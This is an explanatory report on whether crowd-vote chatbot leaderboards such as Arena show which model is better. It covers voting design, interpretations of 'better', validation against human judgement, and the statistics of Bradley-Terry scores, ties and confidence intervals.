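# Do human preference rankings of chatbots show which model is better, and how can that be checked?

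## What a chatbot vote is and what "better" can mean

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaderboards rank the models by their scores on a test with known answers. Others rank them by the votes of people who read two answers to the same request, without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the one they prefer. Arena is the largest leaderboard built on such votes.

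Arena has had several names, and the literature uses all of them. LMArena, as the company called itself in 2025, says it began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and LMSYS, an academic research group, and then became Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, dates the first votes to April 2023. According to Arena's blog, the project became a company in spring 2025, began selling evaluations that September and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

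In January 2024 the researchers had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. On 22 November 2026 Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The company also runs rankings for images, video, web search and programming. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes in total and more than 10 million visitors a month. He also put annualized revenue (a year's income at the current pace) above $100 million. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

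Arena's revenue comes from selling AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses drawn from its users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena therefore earns its money partly from the kind of firms whose models it ranks.

### From prompt to vote

Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She opens Arena's Battle Mode and types her request. Arena sets no questions of its own, so users can ask anything. The site picks two models, sends her prompt to both and shows her the answers side by side, without the models' names. She can then vote for either answer, for "tie" or for "both are bad".

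A voter who cannot decide yet can keep writing to both models and vote later, but few people do. In the data that Chiang and colleagues describe, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange. Answers averaged 269 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or a couple of short paragraphs.

After she votes, the site reveals both models' names and picks new models for her next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Some names are codenames because developers also use the site to try out models before release.

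Several rules keep the comparison blind. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the public ranking only if they were cast before the voter learned the models' names. Arena also excludes votes from a mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. A model can still reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its maker, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

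Arena does not pay voters and tells them that they need not vote if they are unsure. The votes therefore come from people who chose to visit, brought their own request and had a strong enough opinion to vote. Visitors who read both answers and leave without voting have no effect on the ranking.

Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a large crowd of strangers will not apply one grading scale consistently, so voters choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Two people might give the same letter a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two letters they would rather send. However, a vote records only which answer the voter preferred, not how strongly or why. A voter who finds answer A slightly easier to read and a voter who spots a dangerous mistake in answer B cast the same vote. Other designs record a little more information. NVIDIA's documentation for a similar voting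 tool lists five grades of preference, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B".

Arena uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry score for each model, fitted so that the difference between two scores gives the odds that one model beats the other. According to Arena's guide to the rankings (2026), the public table lists each model's score with a margin of error, its rank, the range of ranks that the margin allows, and its number of votes.

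### Why there is no answer key

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known correct answers, and a program checks the model's output against them. Two examples are MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Chiang and colleagues argue that these tests miss much of what people do with chatbots because the questions are not open-ended, and that the questions can leak into training data. They also argue that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

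A good letter from the tenant to her landlord could be firm or conciliatory, and a paragraph or a full page long. Two excellent letters might have almost no sentences in common, so a stored sample letter would be useless as an answer key. Which letter is better depends partly on what the tenant wants from her landlord, and she knows that better than an examiner does.

Parts of the letter do have right answers. If it gives a legal deadline for repairs, someone can check that deadline against the statute. The letter as a whole has no right answer to check against, because judging it means weighing a correct deadline against tone, length and clarity. In its documentation, NVIDIA advises developers to ask people where no ground truth exists and to use an automatic measure where one does. Visitors to Arena may type in a sum or ask for a poem, and Arena collects a preference in both cases, even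 though only the sum has a result that anyone could check.

### Win rate

The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of decisive votes that a model wins. A vote is decisive if the voter picks a winner. Suppose voters compare models A and B 120 times. They choose A 57 times and B 43 times, call a tie 12 times, and reject both answers 8 times. That leaves 100 decisive votes, so A's win rate against B is 57%.

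This number counts only decisive votes, and fewer than half of all 120 voters (47.5%) preferred A outright. A win rate also doesn't show whether either model is good, because two poor models can produce the same 57 to 43 split as two excellent ones.

Analysts also average a model's win rates across its opponents. If model A wins 57% of votes against B, 65% against C and 40% against D, its average is 54%, although most voters who compare A with D prefer D.

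A win rate of 57% would be a very large lead at the top of the current ranking. Arena uses the chess rating scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a 57% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 49 points. On 22 November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520. That seven-point lead gives Carbon an expected win rate of about 51%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place, had 1,493 points, so it should still win about 45 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader.

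### Three readings of "statistically superior"

When one model ranks above another in such a table, people may call it statistically superior. That phrase can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

On the majority reading, "A is better than B" means that people prefer A in more than half of the whole population of votes between the two. This idealized population consists of all the decisive votes that visitors like Arena's would cast on this pair, with prompts like theirs, if the voting never stopped. In symbols, the claim is that *p* > 1/2, where *p* is the probability that a decisive vote between A and B goes to A. Chiang and colleagues try to estimate a quantity of this kind. They define a model's true score by the probability distribution that generates the votes and treat the collected votes as a sample from it. Even a *p* of 50.1% satisfies the claim.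 The claim also does not cover people who never visit the site or prompts that nobody brings there.

On the significance reading, "better" means that two equally popular models would seldom produce a lead as large as A's through sampling error alone. Researchers usually take "seldom" to mean less than 5% of the time. The 57 wins in 100 don't meet that standard, because if voters were evenly divided, one model or the other would get at least 57 wins in about one in five samples of 100 votes. With 570 wins in 1,000 votes, the win rate is the same, but sampling error alone would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in 50,000 samples.

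On the quality reading, A is better than B if the content of its answers is more accurate, more complete or more useful to the person who asked. A stricter version requires A to be at least as good as B on every criterion that matters and better on at least one. A verdict on this stricter reading holds whatever weight a reader gives each criterion, but the standard is hard to meet because a model that writes more complete answers will often write longer ones. If A's answers are more complete but less brief than B's, someone has to decide how much weight to give each criterion before calling either model better.

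Each of these claims can be true while another is false, as the example of the tenant's letter shows. Suppose 51% of all voters would prefer A's letters to B's, and Arena has collected 1,000 decisive votes on the pair. The majority reading is true by assumption, but A can expect only about 510 wins. Chance could easily produce that lead, and in about a quarter of such samples A would finish behind B. The top two models in November were about this far apart. In the ranking for software questions on the same day, Arena (2026) had the leader one point ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.1%.

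That software ranking rests on 3,086,586 votes, but the total is a poor guide to the certainty of any one comparison, because those votes cover hundreds of models. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so even the nine million votes of the full text ranking would come to only about 100 per pair if Arena divided them evenly. The evidence on a leading pair is better than this average suggests, because Arena concentrates votes on some pairs and the scores draw on each model's results against all its opponents.

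Suppose that A and B write the same letter, except that A adds headings and bold type, and A wins 5,400 of 10,000 decisive votes. Luck cannot plausibly explain that lead, so a majority of the population almost certainly prefers A. But the two letters have the same content, so A has no advantage in substance. Clear layout is arguably a merit in itself, which would make A better on that one criterion. Anyone who reports the result should specify that A is better on layout, because a reader who hears only that A is "better" will probably assume that its advice is sounder.

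A model can also have a statistically significant lead when no majority of visitors prefers it. If fifteen models are equally popular, an analyst who tests each of their 105 pairs separately at the 5% level should expect about five significant leads by chance. A group that organizes to vote for one model could also give it a lead far larger than chance would produce, without changing what other visitors prefer.

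The hardest case for a leaderboard is when the answer with better content loses the vote. If B's letter gives the correct legal deadline for repairs and A's gives a wrong one in warmer, more confident prose, tenants who do not know the law may well prefer A's. Collecting more votes would only make it more certain that voters prefer the letter with the mistake.

A defender of voting can argue that the answer users prefer in everyday conversation is the better one, because there is no standard above what they like. This is reasonable for a birthday poem. The argument fits the tenant's letter less well, even without putting an expert's taste above hers. She wanted her boiler repaired, and she would probably change her own vote if she learned that the deadline was wrong. Arena records what she prefers when she votes, which can differ from what she would prefer if she knew the facts.

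Arena prints the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" above its text ranking. The scores can provide evidence about all three readings of "better", though not equally, and the rest of this report examines which of them a leaderboard supports.

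## Why rankings of open-ended answers are tested against human judgement

Researchers usually defend a new automatic score for open-ended text by showing that it agrees with human judgement. MAUVE, for example, measures how closely a model's writing resembles human writing. To test it, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, paid 214 crowdworkers to compare continuations of web articles. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the workers' choices and checked whether MAUVE ranked the sources of the text in a similar order. They write that a good metric should correlate highly with human judgments, "assuming that human evaluators represent a gold standard".

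Testing against human judgement is older than chatbots. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes it as typical of research on machine translation and summarization. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), researchers still initially validate most metrics this way, although the human judgements they use vary in quality and quantity. Many researchers now use Arena's ranking as the human reference instead of recruiting their own raters.

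### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the case for testing a ranking method against people runs roughly like this:

1. For open-ended requests, no answer key or formula settles which of two answers is better.
2. People who read both answers can often tell which is better.
3. When many people judge many pairs, their individual slips largely cancel out, so their combined ranking is a good guide to which model is better.
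4. A method that ranks models by quality should therefore come close to the people's ranking, and a method that departs far from it is probably wrong.

Few researchers dispute that open-ended questions lack an answer key. Pillutla and colleagues want text that is coherent, fluent, creative and engaging, but they find these criteria hard to define mathematically, so their metric, MAUVE, measures how closely text resembles human writing. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, finds that programs that count the words an answer shares with a stored answer give low marks to good answers that use different words.

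The claim that people can tell which answer is better is more contentious, because it can mean three things.

On the constitutive version, people can tell which answer is better because a good conversational answer is simply one that people prefer, just as a joke is funny only if someone laughs at it. Arena often describes its aim in these terms. Its leaderboard is "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer", and a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". The French government makes a similar but more modest claim for its leaderboard. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the ranking is only indicative and reflects users' relative preferences, not performance on particular tasks.

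The evidential version holds that an answer's quality exists apart from anyone's opinion of it, and that people are the best available instrument for measuring it. This is the natural reading of "gold standard", since a standard is used to calibrate other instruments. Becker and colleagues call human evaluation the most reliable approach to the nuanced and subjective aspects of text, and describe automatic metrics as proxies for quality. Pillutla and colleagues concede in a footnote that human evaluation is not always consistent, but they still call it the gold standard, on the grounds that an instrument with faults can be better than the alternatives.

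On the predictive version, votes matter because they predict which model people will use or be satisfied with. Arena's founders have also appealed to satisfaction. On a 2024 conference slide, Chiang and colleagues called "human satisfaction" "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

### When the voters and an expert disagree

In the earlier example of the two letters to the landlord, suppose 60 of 100 tenants vote for letter A, which gives the wrong legal deadline. A housing lawyer who has checked the statute prefers letter B.

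If an answer is good because people prefer it, then A is the better letter, even though the lawyer disagrees. A defender of this view might count only the preferences that tenants would keep once they knew the law. That is sensible, but the votes would then be fallible evidence of what better-informed tenants would choose, rather than the standard itself.

If votes are evidence of quality, whoever can better judge the disputed point should decide it. The lawyer can better judge the deadline, but the tenant may be better able to judge whether the letter takes the approach she wanted with her landlord. In *Search Arena*, a study of chatbots that search the web, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) do not treat the preferred answer as objectively "correct", but they argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. An expert who reads the prompt afterwards may be judging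 an answer to a slightly different question.

Chiang and colleagues relied on the evidential version when they checked Arena's votes. They asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same comparisons without knowing the models' names, and to check the answers' facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students agreed with one another somewhat more often than with Arena's users. The researchers attributed most of that gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. So the people who set up a leaderboard of preferences regarded some preferences as mistaken, which makes sense only if one answer can be better than another regardless of which one a voter prefers.

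If votes are forecasts, neither the tenants nor the lawyer can determine which model is better when the votes are cast. If tenants keep returning to A's model, their votes were a good forecast, even though the lawyer was right about the law. If their letters fail and they switch to B's model, the lawyer's opinion was the better forecast.

### How well each version holds up

The constitutive version, on which users' preference is what makes an answer better, is hardest to defend for requests that have a right answer, and Arena's users make many such requests. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined votes that Arena had released from April to July 2025. They had two language models mark the answers to mathematical problems and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which both models agreed. In 23% of these, exactly one answer was correct, and users chose it only 74% of the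 time. It would be odd to call a wrong answer better because users preferred it.

A defender can limit the claim to matters of taste, and the same data give this some support. Both answers were correct in 67% of the comparisons, yet users still named a winner 56% of the time. Jung and colleagues suggest that the style of explanation influenced these choices. If a reader finds a short derivation clearer than a long one, nobody can correct her. But a single request often involves both taste and fact, as the tenant's letter does, and a voter gives one verdict on both.

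When the best answer is a matter of taste, a ranking depends on whose preferences are counted. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, and the difference from half could be due to chance. They argue that votes on such prompts depend on the voter's values, so a different set of voters could produce a different ranking. Arena accepts that preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex", and responds by letting everyone take part. However, open participation does not guarantee a representative group of voters, and Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

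The evidential version can hold despite a lot of human error, provided that the errors are random. Suppose that model A alone gets the facts right on 15% of prompts, B alone does on 5%, and they are equally accurate on the other 80%. If voters always chose the accurate answer when only one model was accurate, and split evenly on the rest, A's win rate would be 55%. If they chose the accurate answer only 74% of the time, it would fall to 52.4%. A would still lead, and enough votes would make the lead detectable.

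Errors that voters share are more damaging. Suppose voters also like B's manner, so that B wins 54% of the prompts on which the two are equally accurate. A's win rate is then 49.2%, which puts B ahead. If voters with the same taste had caught every factual error, A would have won 51.8% and come out ahead instead.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined how different faults in a text affect human ratings of its quality. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten types of fault, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from one to five. Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

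The raters in that result may have noticed the false statements and not minded them much, which a defender of the constitutive version could accept, or they may have missed them. A second experiment suggests that missed errors are at least part of the explanation. The researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers had overlooked factual errors, and they overlooked more of them when the answer sounded confident.

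These raters were paid to judge other people's requests, and the models dated from 2023. Arena can fairly reply that its own voters are unpaid and judge prompts they care about, and that many are experts in their subjects. But voters who care about a question may still not know the answer, and Arena's own users picked the correct sum only 74% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues found a similar weakness among people using search chatbots. Answers with more citations that supported their claims tended to win, but so did answers with more irrelevant citations, and the two associations were almost equally strong. The analysis is correlational, so it cannot prove that the irrelevant citations won the votes.

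Hosking and colleagues call human evaluation necessary, describe its results as "useful but imperfect proxies", and recommend trained raters and more careful ways of combining their judgments. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that raters vary and urge researchers to report how much those raters agree. The two groups still disagree, mostly about whether one overall preference can represent overall quality.

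Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are harsher in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concluding that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical queries. As evidence, they cite developers' private testing on Arena and unequal access to its data, but neither shows that voters reward persuasion.

The predictive version is the easiest to state as a testable claim, but it has the least direct evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 and found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Respondents gave different reasons for choosing each product: answer quality for Claude, the interface for ChatGPT and word of mouth for DeepSeek. An Arena vote reflects only answer quality, because Arena shows every model's answer in the same window. The survey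 is a weak test because it recruited mainly from technology forums, and only about 40 people completed the detailed ratings for Claude and for DeepSeek. It also asked people to rate each product as a whole, whereas Arena's voters compare single answers.

There are other reasons to expect a gap between votes and later use. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data come only from users who decide to visit the site and vote, while people who do neither also choose chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's repeated votes on unchanged models to study how people's standards rise over time. Rising standards need not alter the ranking, since users could mark every model down equally, but a highly ranked model may still disappoint them. The 2017 survey also reports that, for some kinds of text, people's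 ratings often fail to correlate with how well the text works when readers use it for a task.

### Reproducing the votes and validating the votes

These doubts about votes also apply to any method that researchers validate with votes. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank one another's answers, combined the rankings with voting rules, and compared the final order with Arena's. They write that high agreement indicates that the method can approximate collective human judgments, which is a reasonable conclusion. But it would be circular to cite that agreement as proof that Arena's ranking is right, because the evidence for the method is that it matches Arena's votes.

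The term "ground truth" can make it easier to mistake the answer people prefer for the better one. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), automatic judges have to predict users' choices in 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, and the paper calls each choice the "ground truth user label". The label accurately records which website the user chose, but that website may not be the better one.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by treating two questions separately. The first is whether a method reproduces human votes, which they can test by comparing its predictions with votes not used to develop it. The second is whether the votes measure what people think they measure, which requires evidence beyond the votes themselves.

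*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) introduces a metric that orders eight text sources almost exactly as human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on which text makes sense. The human ranking comes from 3,240 comparisons that Pillutla's team had released by 2021, all of them involving text from GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. The high correlation doesn't show whether the raters' judgments were sound, or whether people would judge a modern chatbot's answers in the same way.

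The evidence needed to validate the votes depends on the version of the argument. Someone who holds the constitutive version has little left to prove, but can still ask whether voters would make the same choice a week later and whether they resemble the people whose preferences are at issue. Testing the evidential version requires cases in which the right answer is known independently, such as the mathematical problems that Jung and colleagues used. Pillutla and colleagues provided another such case by mixing human-written passages with machine-written ones and asking raters which seemed more human-like. The raters put the human writing far ahead, with a Bradley-Terry score of 47 against 16 for the best version of GPT-2. This is good evidence that they could recognize human writing, but not that they could spot a false statement. To test the predictive version, researchers would have to follow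 voters over time and record which models they kept using and how satisfied they were.

A method can agree with voters without detecting quality. If newer models usually win more votes, a list of models sorted by release date will agree fairly well with Arena's ranking, although nobody needs to read any answers to produce it. Agreement is still necessary for a method that claims to stand in for voters, but it may not be for a method with a different aim. A program that checked the legal deadline in every letter might match the tenants' votes poorly and still be the better guide to which letters state the law correctly.

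## How votes become scores and when a lead exceeds chance

Arena reduces millions of separate votes to one number per model by fitting a formula to all of them together. The calculation starts from a table of win rates with a row and a column for every model, which Chiang and colleagues call the win matrix. Each cell holds the share of votes that one model wins against another. Suppose voters compare three models, and each pair gets 100 decisive votes:

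| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 57% | 60% |
| B wins | 43% | – | 60% |
| C wins | 40% | 40% | – |

Ranking three models from such a table is easy, but Arena has 427, and many pairs have few or no votes because models join and leave the site at different times. Averaging each row would also be misleading, since a model compared mostly with weak opponents wins more often than an equally good model compared with strong ones. Arena therefore uses a score that accounts for each opponent's strength.

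### From win rates to scores

The formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If model A has the score a and model B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so an analyst can add the same number to every score without changing any prediction. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the others from there.

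To find the scores, a computer uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote's actual outcome. The computer multiplies these probabilities together and adjusts the scores until the product is as large as possible. (In practice it adds logarithms, because a product of millions of fractions is too small to store.)

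In the example, A's odds against B are 57 to 43 and B's odds against C are 60 to 40. Multiplying the two odds gives A a 66.5% chance against C, but A won only 60% of those votes. No set of three scores can match all three results, so the fit approximates them. It gives A a score of 0.50, B 0.31 and C zero, which correspond to win rates of 54.7% for A over B, 57.7% for B over C and 62.3% for A over C. All three rates differ from the observed ones, but each model's total wins match. For example, the fitted rates give A 117 wins in its 200 votes, the same number it received. With 100 votes per pair, differences this small between fitted and observed rates could be chance, but larger ones can mean that one score per model is not enough.

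Arena then converts the scores to the scale used in chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

The two formulas differ only in their units. Multiplying a score by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303) converts it to chess points, which puts A 33 points above B and 87 above C. Adding a constant then moves all the ratings into a familiar range, so a rating of 1,527 is meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same table. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the conversion "purely cosmetic". They describe it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the chess scale only if the original scores are base-10 logarithms.

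### Correcting for pairs with more votes

The example gave each pair of models the same number of votes, but on Arena the number varies widely between pairs. Chiang and colleagues sent more votes to the pairs where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing, but it reduced the votes needed to estimate the scores by only about 5%. Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives public models equal chances of selection, with some adjustments. New models still have fewer votes than old ones.

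The fitted scores also depend on how many votes each pair receives. Suppose 900 votes had compared A with B instead of 100, and A had still won 57% of them. That result would weigh nine times as much in the fit, and A's lead over B would grow from 33 points to 46, although every win rate in the table stayed the same. Arena avoids this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. Each of the 900 votes then counts for a ninth as much, and the lead returns to 33 points.

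Arena says this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. That is true in the limited sense that, with enough votes, the weighted scores approach the ones that equal voting on every pair would give. The weights don't correct voters' own biases. They also have a drawback, because a few votes on a rare pair can now count for a lot. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, which widened the margins of error.

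### Why Arena stopped updating scores after every vote

Arena used to rank models with the Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo uses the chess formula above to calculate an expected result, but it adjusts the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The number k sets how far a single game can move a rating, and earlier chatbot studies commonly used a k of 32.

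Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, and A wins the first vote and loses the second. The win moves A to 1,016 and B to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected result of 54.6%, so it loses 17.5 points on the second vote and finishes about three points behind B. If the votes arrive in the opposite order, A finishes about three points ahead. Longer runs widen the gap. If A wins ten votes in a row and then loses ten, it finishes about 130 points behind B, although each has won ten votes. Bradley-Terry gives the two equal scores whatever the order of the votes.

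Giving recent games more influence makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that such a score "never converges", which they call both a benefit and a drawback. It can follow a changing population, but it won't settle on a fixed true value even if one exists. A released version of a model usually stays the same, so there is less change to track. Chiang and colleagues explain that they switched to Bradley-Terry because it is better for statistical estimation. Arena adds that the method is efficient to compute and easy to extend with other features of a comparison, such as answer style.

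An analyst can reduce how much Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes by shuffling the votes many times and averaging the ratings. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found that this did not always produce a stable ranking. In one experiment, two runs of 10,000 shuffles each still ranked two of the models differently.

### The same votes, different rankings

Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko, a 1995 extension of Elo, and with a fourth method based on random walks between models. Alongside each model's rating, Glicko stores a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. New results move an uncertain rating further than a well-established one. Glicko also accounts for the opponent's uncertainty when it calculates the expected result. If the opponent's deviation is 350 points, it first shrinks the gap between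 the two ratings to 67% of its size.

The researchers used two sets of votes. One came from Arena and had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The other came from SLAM, a tool for comparing models on specialized tasks, and had only 2,858 comparisons, spread almost evenly across 11 models.

The researchers first checked whether each method's ranking kept three models in order when voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. They then fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and used it to predict how many votes each model would win in the remaining quarter. A prediction score (F1) of 1 means the predicted and actual numbers of wins match.

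| Method | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rankings differed noticeably on the Arena votes. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.94 between Elo and Bradley-Terry but only 0.81 between Bradley-Terry and Glicko. On the balanced SLAM votes, all three correlations were between 0.93 and 0.99. So the choice of method matters most when some models have far more votes than others, which is normal on a public leaderboard.

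The study is less useful for deciding which ranking is right. Elo predicted the Arena results best, yet Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its rankings depend heavily on k and on the order of the votes. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for most others. They argue against using Bradley-Terry on uneven data partly because, they say, it overestimated GPT-4 Turbo's strength. They attribute the overestimate to a known difficulty with rare events, but GPT-4 Turbo lost 3,979 of its 16,267 decisive votes, about a quarter, so its losses were not rare. Their prediction score also compares numbers of wins, so a method can score well and still put two close models in the wrong order.

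Their concern about new models is more persuasive. A model that wins most of its first few hundred votes can get a very high Bradley-Terry score, whereas Glicko accounts for the shortage of evidence when it updates the rating. Arena instead waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and then prints a wide margin of error next to the score.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, which are common. In November 2026, Arena's second-placed text model had 20,779 votes in the full table and 15,792 in the table that excludes ties, so about 24% of its votes had no winner. The share was 32% for one older Anthropic model.

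An analyst can drop ties or count each one as half a win for both models. Counting them pulls every win rate towards 50% and every pair of scores closer together. In the first section's example of 120 votes, A led B by 49 points when only the decisive votes counted. If the 20 votes that named no winner count as ties, their half-wins bring A to 67 out of 120, or 55.8%, and its lead shrinks to 41 points.

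The model in first place is 87 points above the model in 100th in Arena's ordinary table, which includes ties, and 113 points above it in the table that excludes them. A gap in the ordinary table therefore slightly understates how often the higher-ranked model wins when voters pick a winner. The order changes little without ties, although one Anthropic model moves up from eleventh to ninth.

Half wins also hide a difference. A pair that always ties and a pair that splits its votes evenly with no ties at all both come out at 50%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) objects that Elo does not account for ties and proposes modelling them separately. The best-known formula for doing this is one that Roger Davidson published in 1970. If u and v are the strengths of A and B (e raised to the power of each score), then

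P(A wins) = u / (u + v + t√(uv)),

P(tie) = t√(uv) / (u + v + t√(uv)).

The number t, which the analyst estimates from the votes, controls how common ties are. If t is zero, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With t at 0.63, two equal models tie 24% of the time and two models 400 points apart tie 15% of the time. When a voter picks a winner, the odds that it is A are still u to v, so the scores keep their usual meaning.

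A tie can mean that two models are close in strength, which is how Davidson's formula treats it, but it can also mean that the prompt was easy. Two models of very different ability will both name the capital of France correctly, giving a voter little reason to prefer either answer. The decisive votes are enough to show which model most people prefer when they have a preference, but someone deciding whether to pay more for the higher-ranked model should also consider how often voters saw no difference.

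### Margins of error

A different sample of voters would have produced slightly different scores. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary by reusing the votes already collected. A computer draws as many votes as were collected, at random, returning each vote to the set after drawing it, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the scores to the drawn votes, then repeats the process many times. In the simplest version, a model's 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

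The alternative is a formula that needs only one fit. In the notation that statisticians use, the estimated variance of the scores is

H⁻¹ S H⁻¹ / n,

where n is the number of votes. H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values, and S measures how much individual votes differ in the direction and strength with which they push the scores. Because S is between two copies of the same term, statisticians call this the sandwich estimator. A simpler formula would assume that H and S are equal, which is true if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The sandwich does not need that assumption, so its intervals remain valid for the best-fitting scores even when the model is wrong.

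Chiang and colleagues tried both methods and chose the sandwich method because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. They also simulated votes between invented models with known scores and found that the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. This checks the calculation, but the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real votes may not do.

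LMArena kept using the bootstrap for its public leaderboard for more than a year after the paper. On 23 July 2025, it switched to a closed-form formula and reported that the two methods gave very similar intervals. It has since published the code, which anyone can run on the votes it releases.

### From intervals to ranks

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own, so it is harder to estimate than the score. A 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time, so about 21 of 427 separate intervals should miss. Any of those errors could place a model on the wrong side of another. A guarantee about the whole ranking requires intervals wide enough that all of them contain their true scores at once 95% of the time. A standard correction for 427 models makes each interval about twice as wide.

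Chiang and colleagues built such a set of intervals and derived an approximate rank from it. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true scores, in which case no model in the table is ranked worse than its true rank. However, a model with few votes and a wide interval can easily be ranked better than its true rank. Ranking each model below every model that could plausibly be ahead of it would prevent this, but could rank some models too low. The researchers acknowledged that the corrected intervals were conservative and published uncorrected ones beside them.

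Arena now uses a different rule. In November of that year, LMArena (2025) announced that each model would have its own rank, based on its score alone, together with a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread follows the approximate rule above. The worst is one plus the number of models whose upper limit is higher than the model's own lower limit. The top of Arena's text table in one version from November 2026 shows how this works:

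| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

Meta's model could score as high as 1,517, while the first Google model could score as low as 1,516 and the second as low as 1,517. Neither Google model is clearly ahead of Meta's, so Meta's best possible rank is first. Anthropic's model could score at most 1,513, which is below the lower limits of both Google models, so its best possible rank is third.

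The margins in this table are about as wide as 95% intervals computed separately for each model. With 4,273 votes, such an interval is roughly ten points either way, and one corrected for ranking all the models at once would be about twenty. The guarantee that Chiang and colleagues worked out for the ranking as a whole therefore doesn't apply to these margins.

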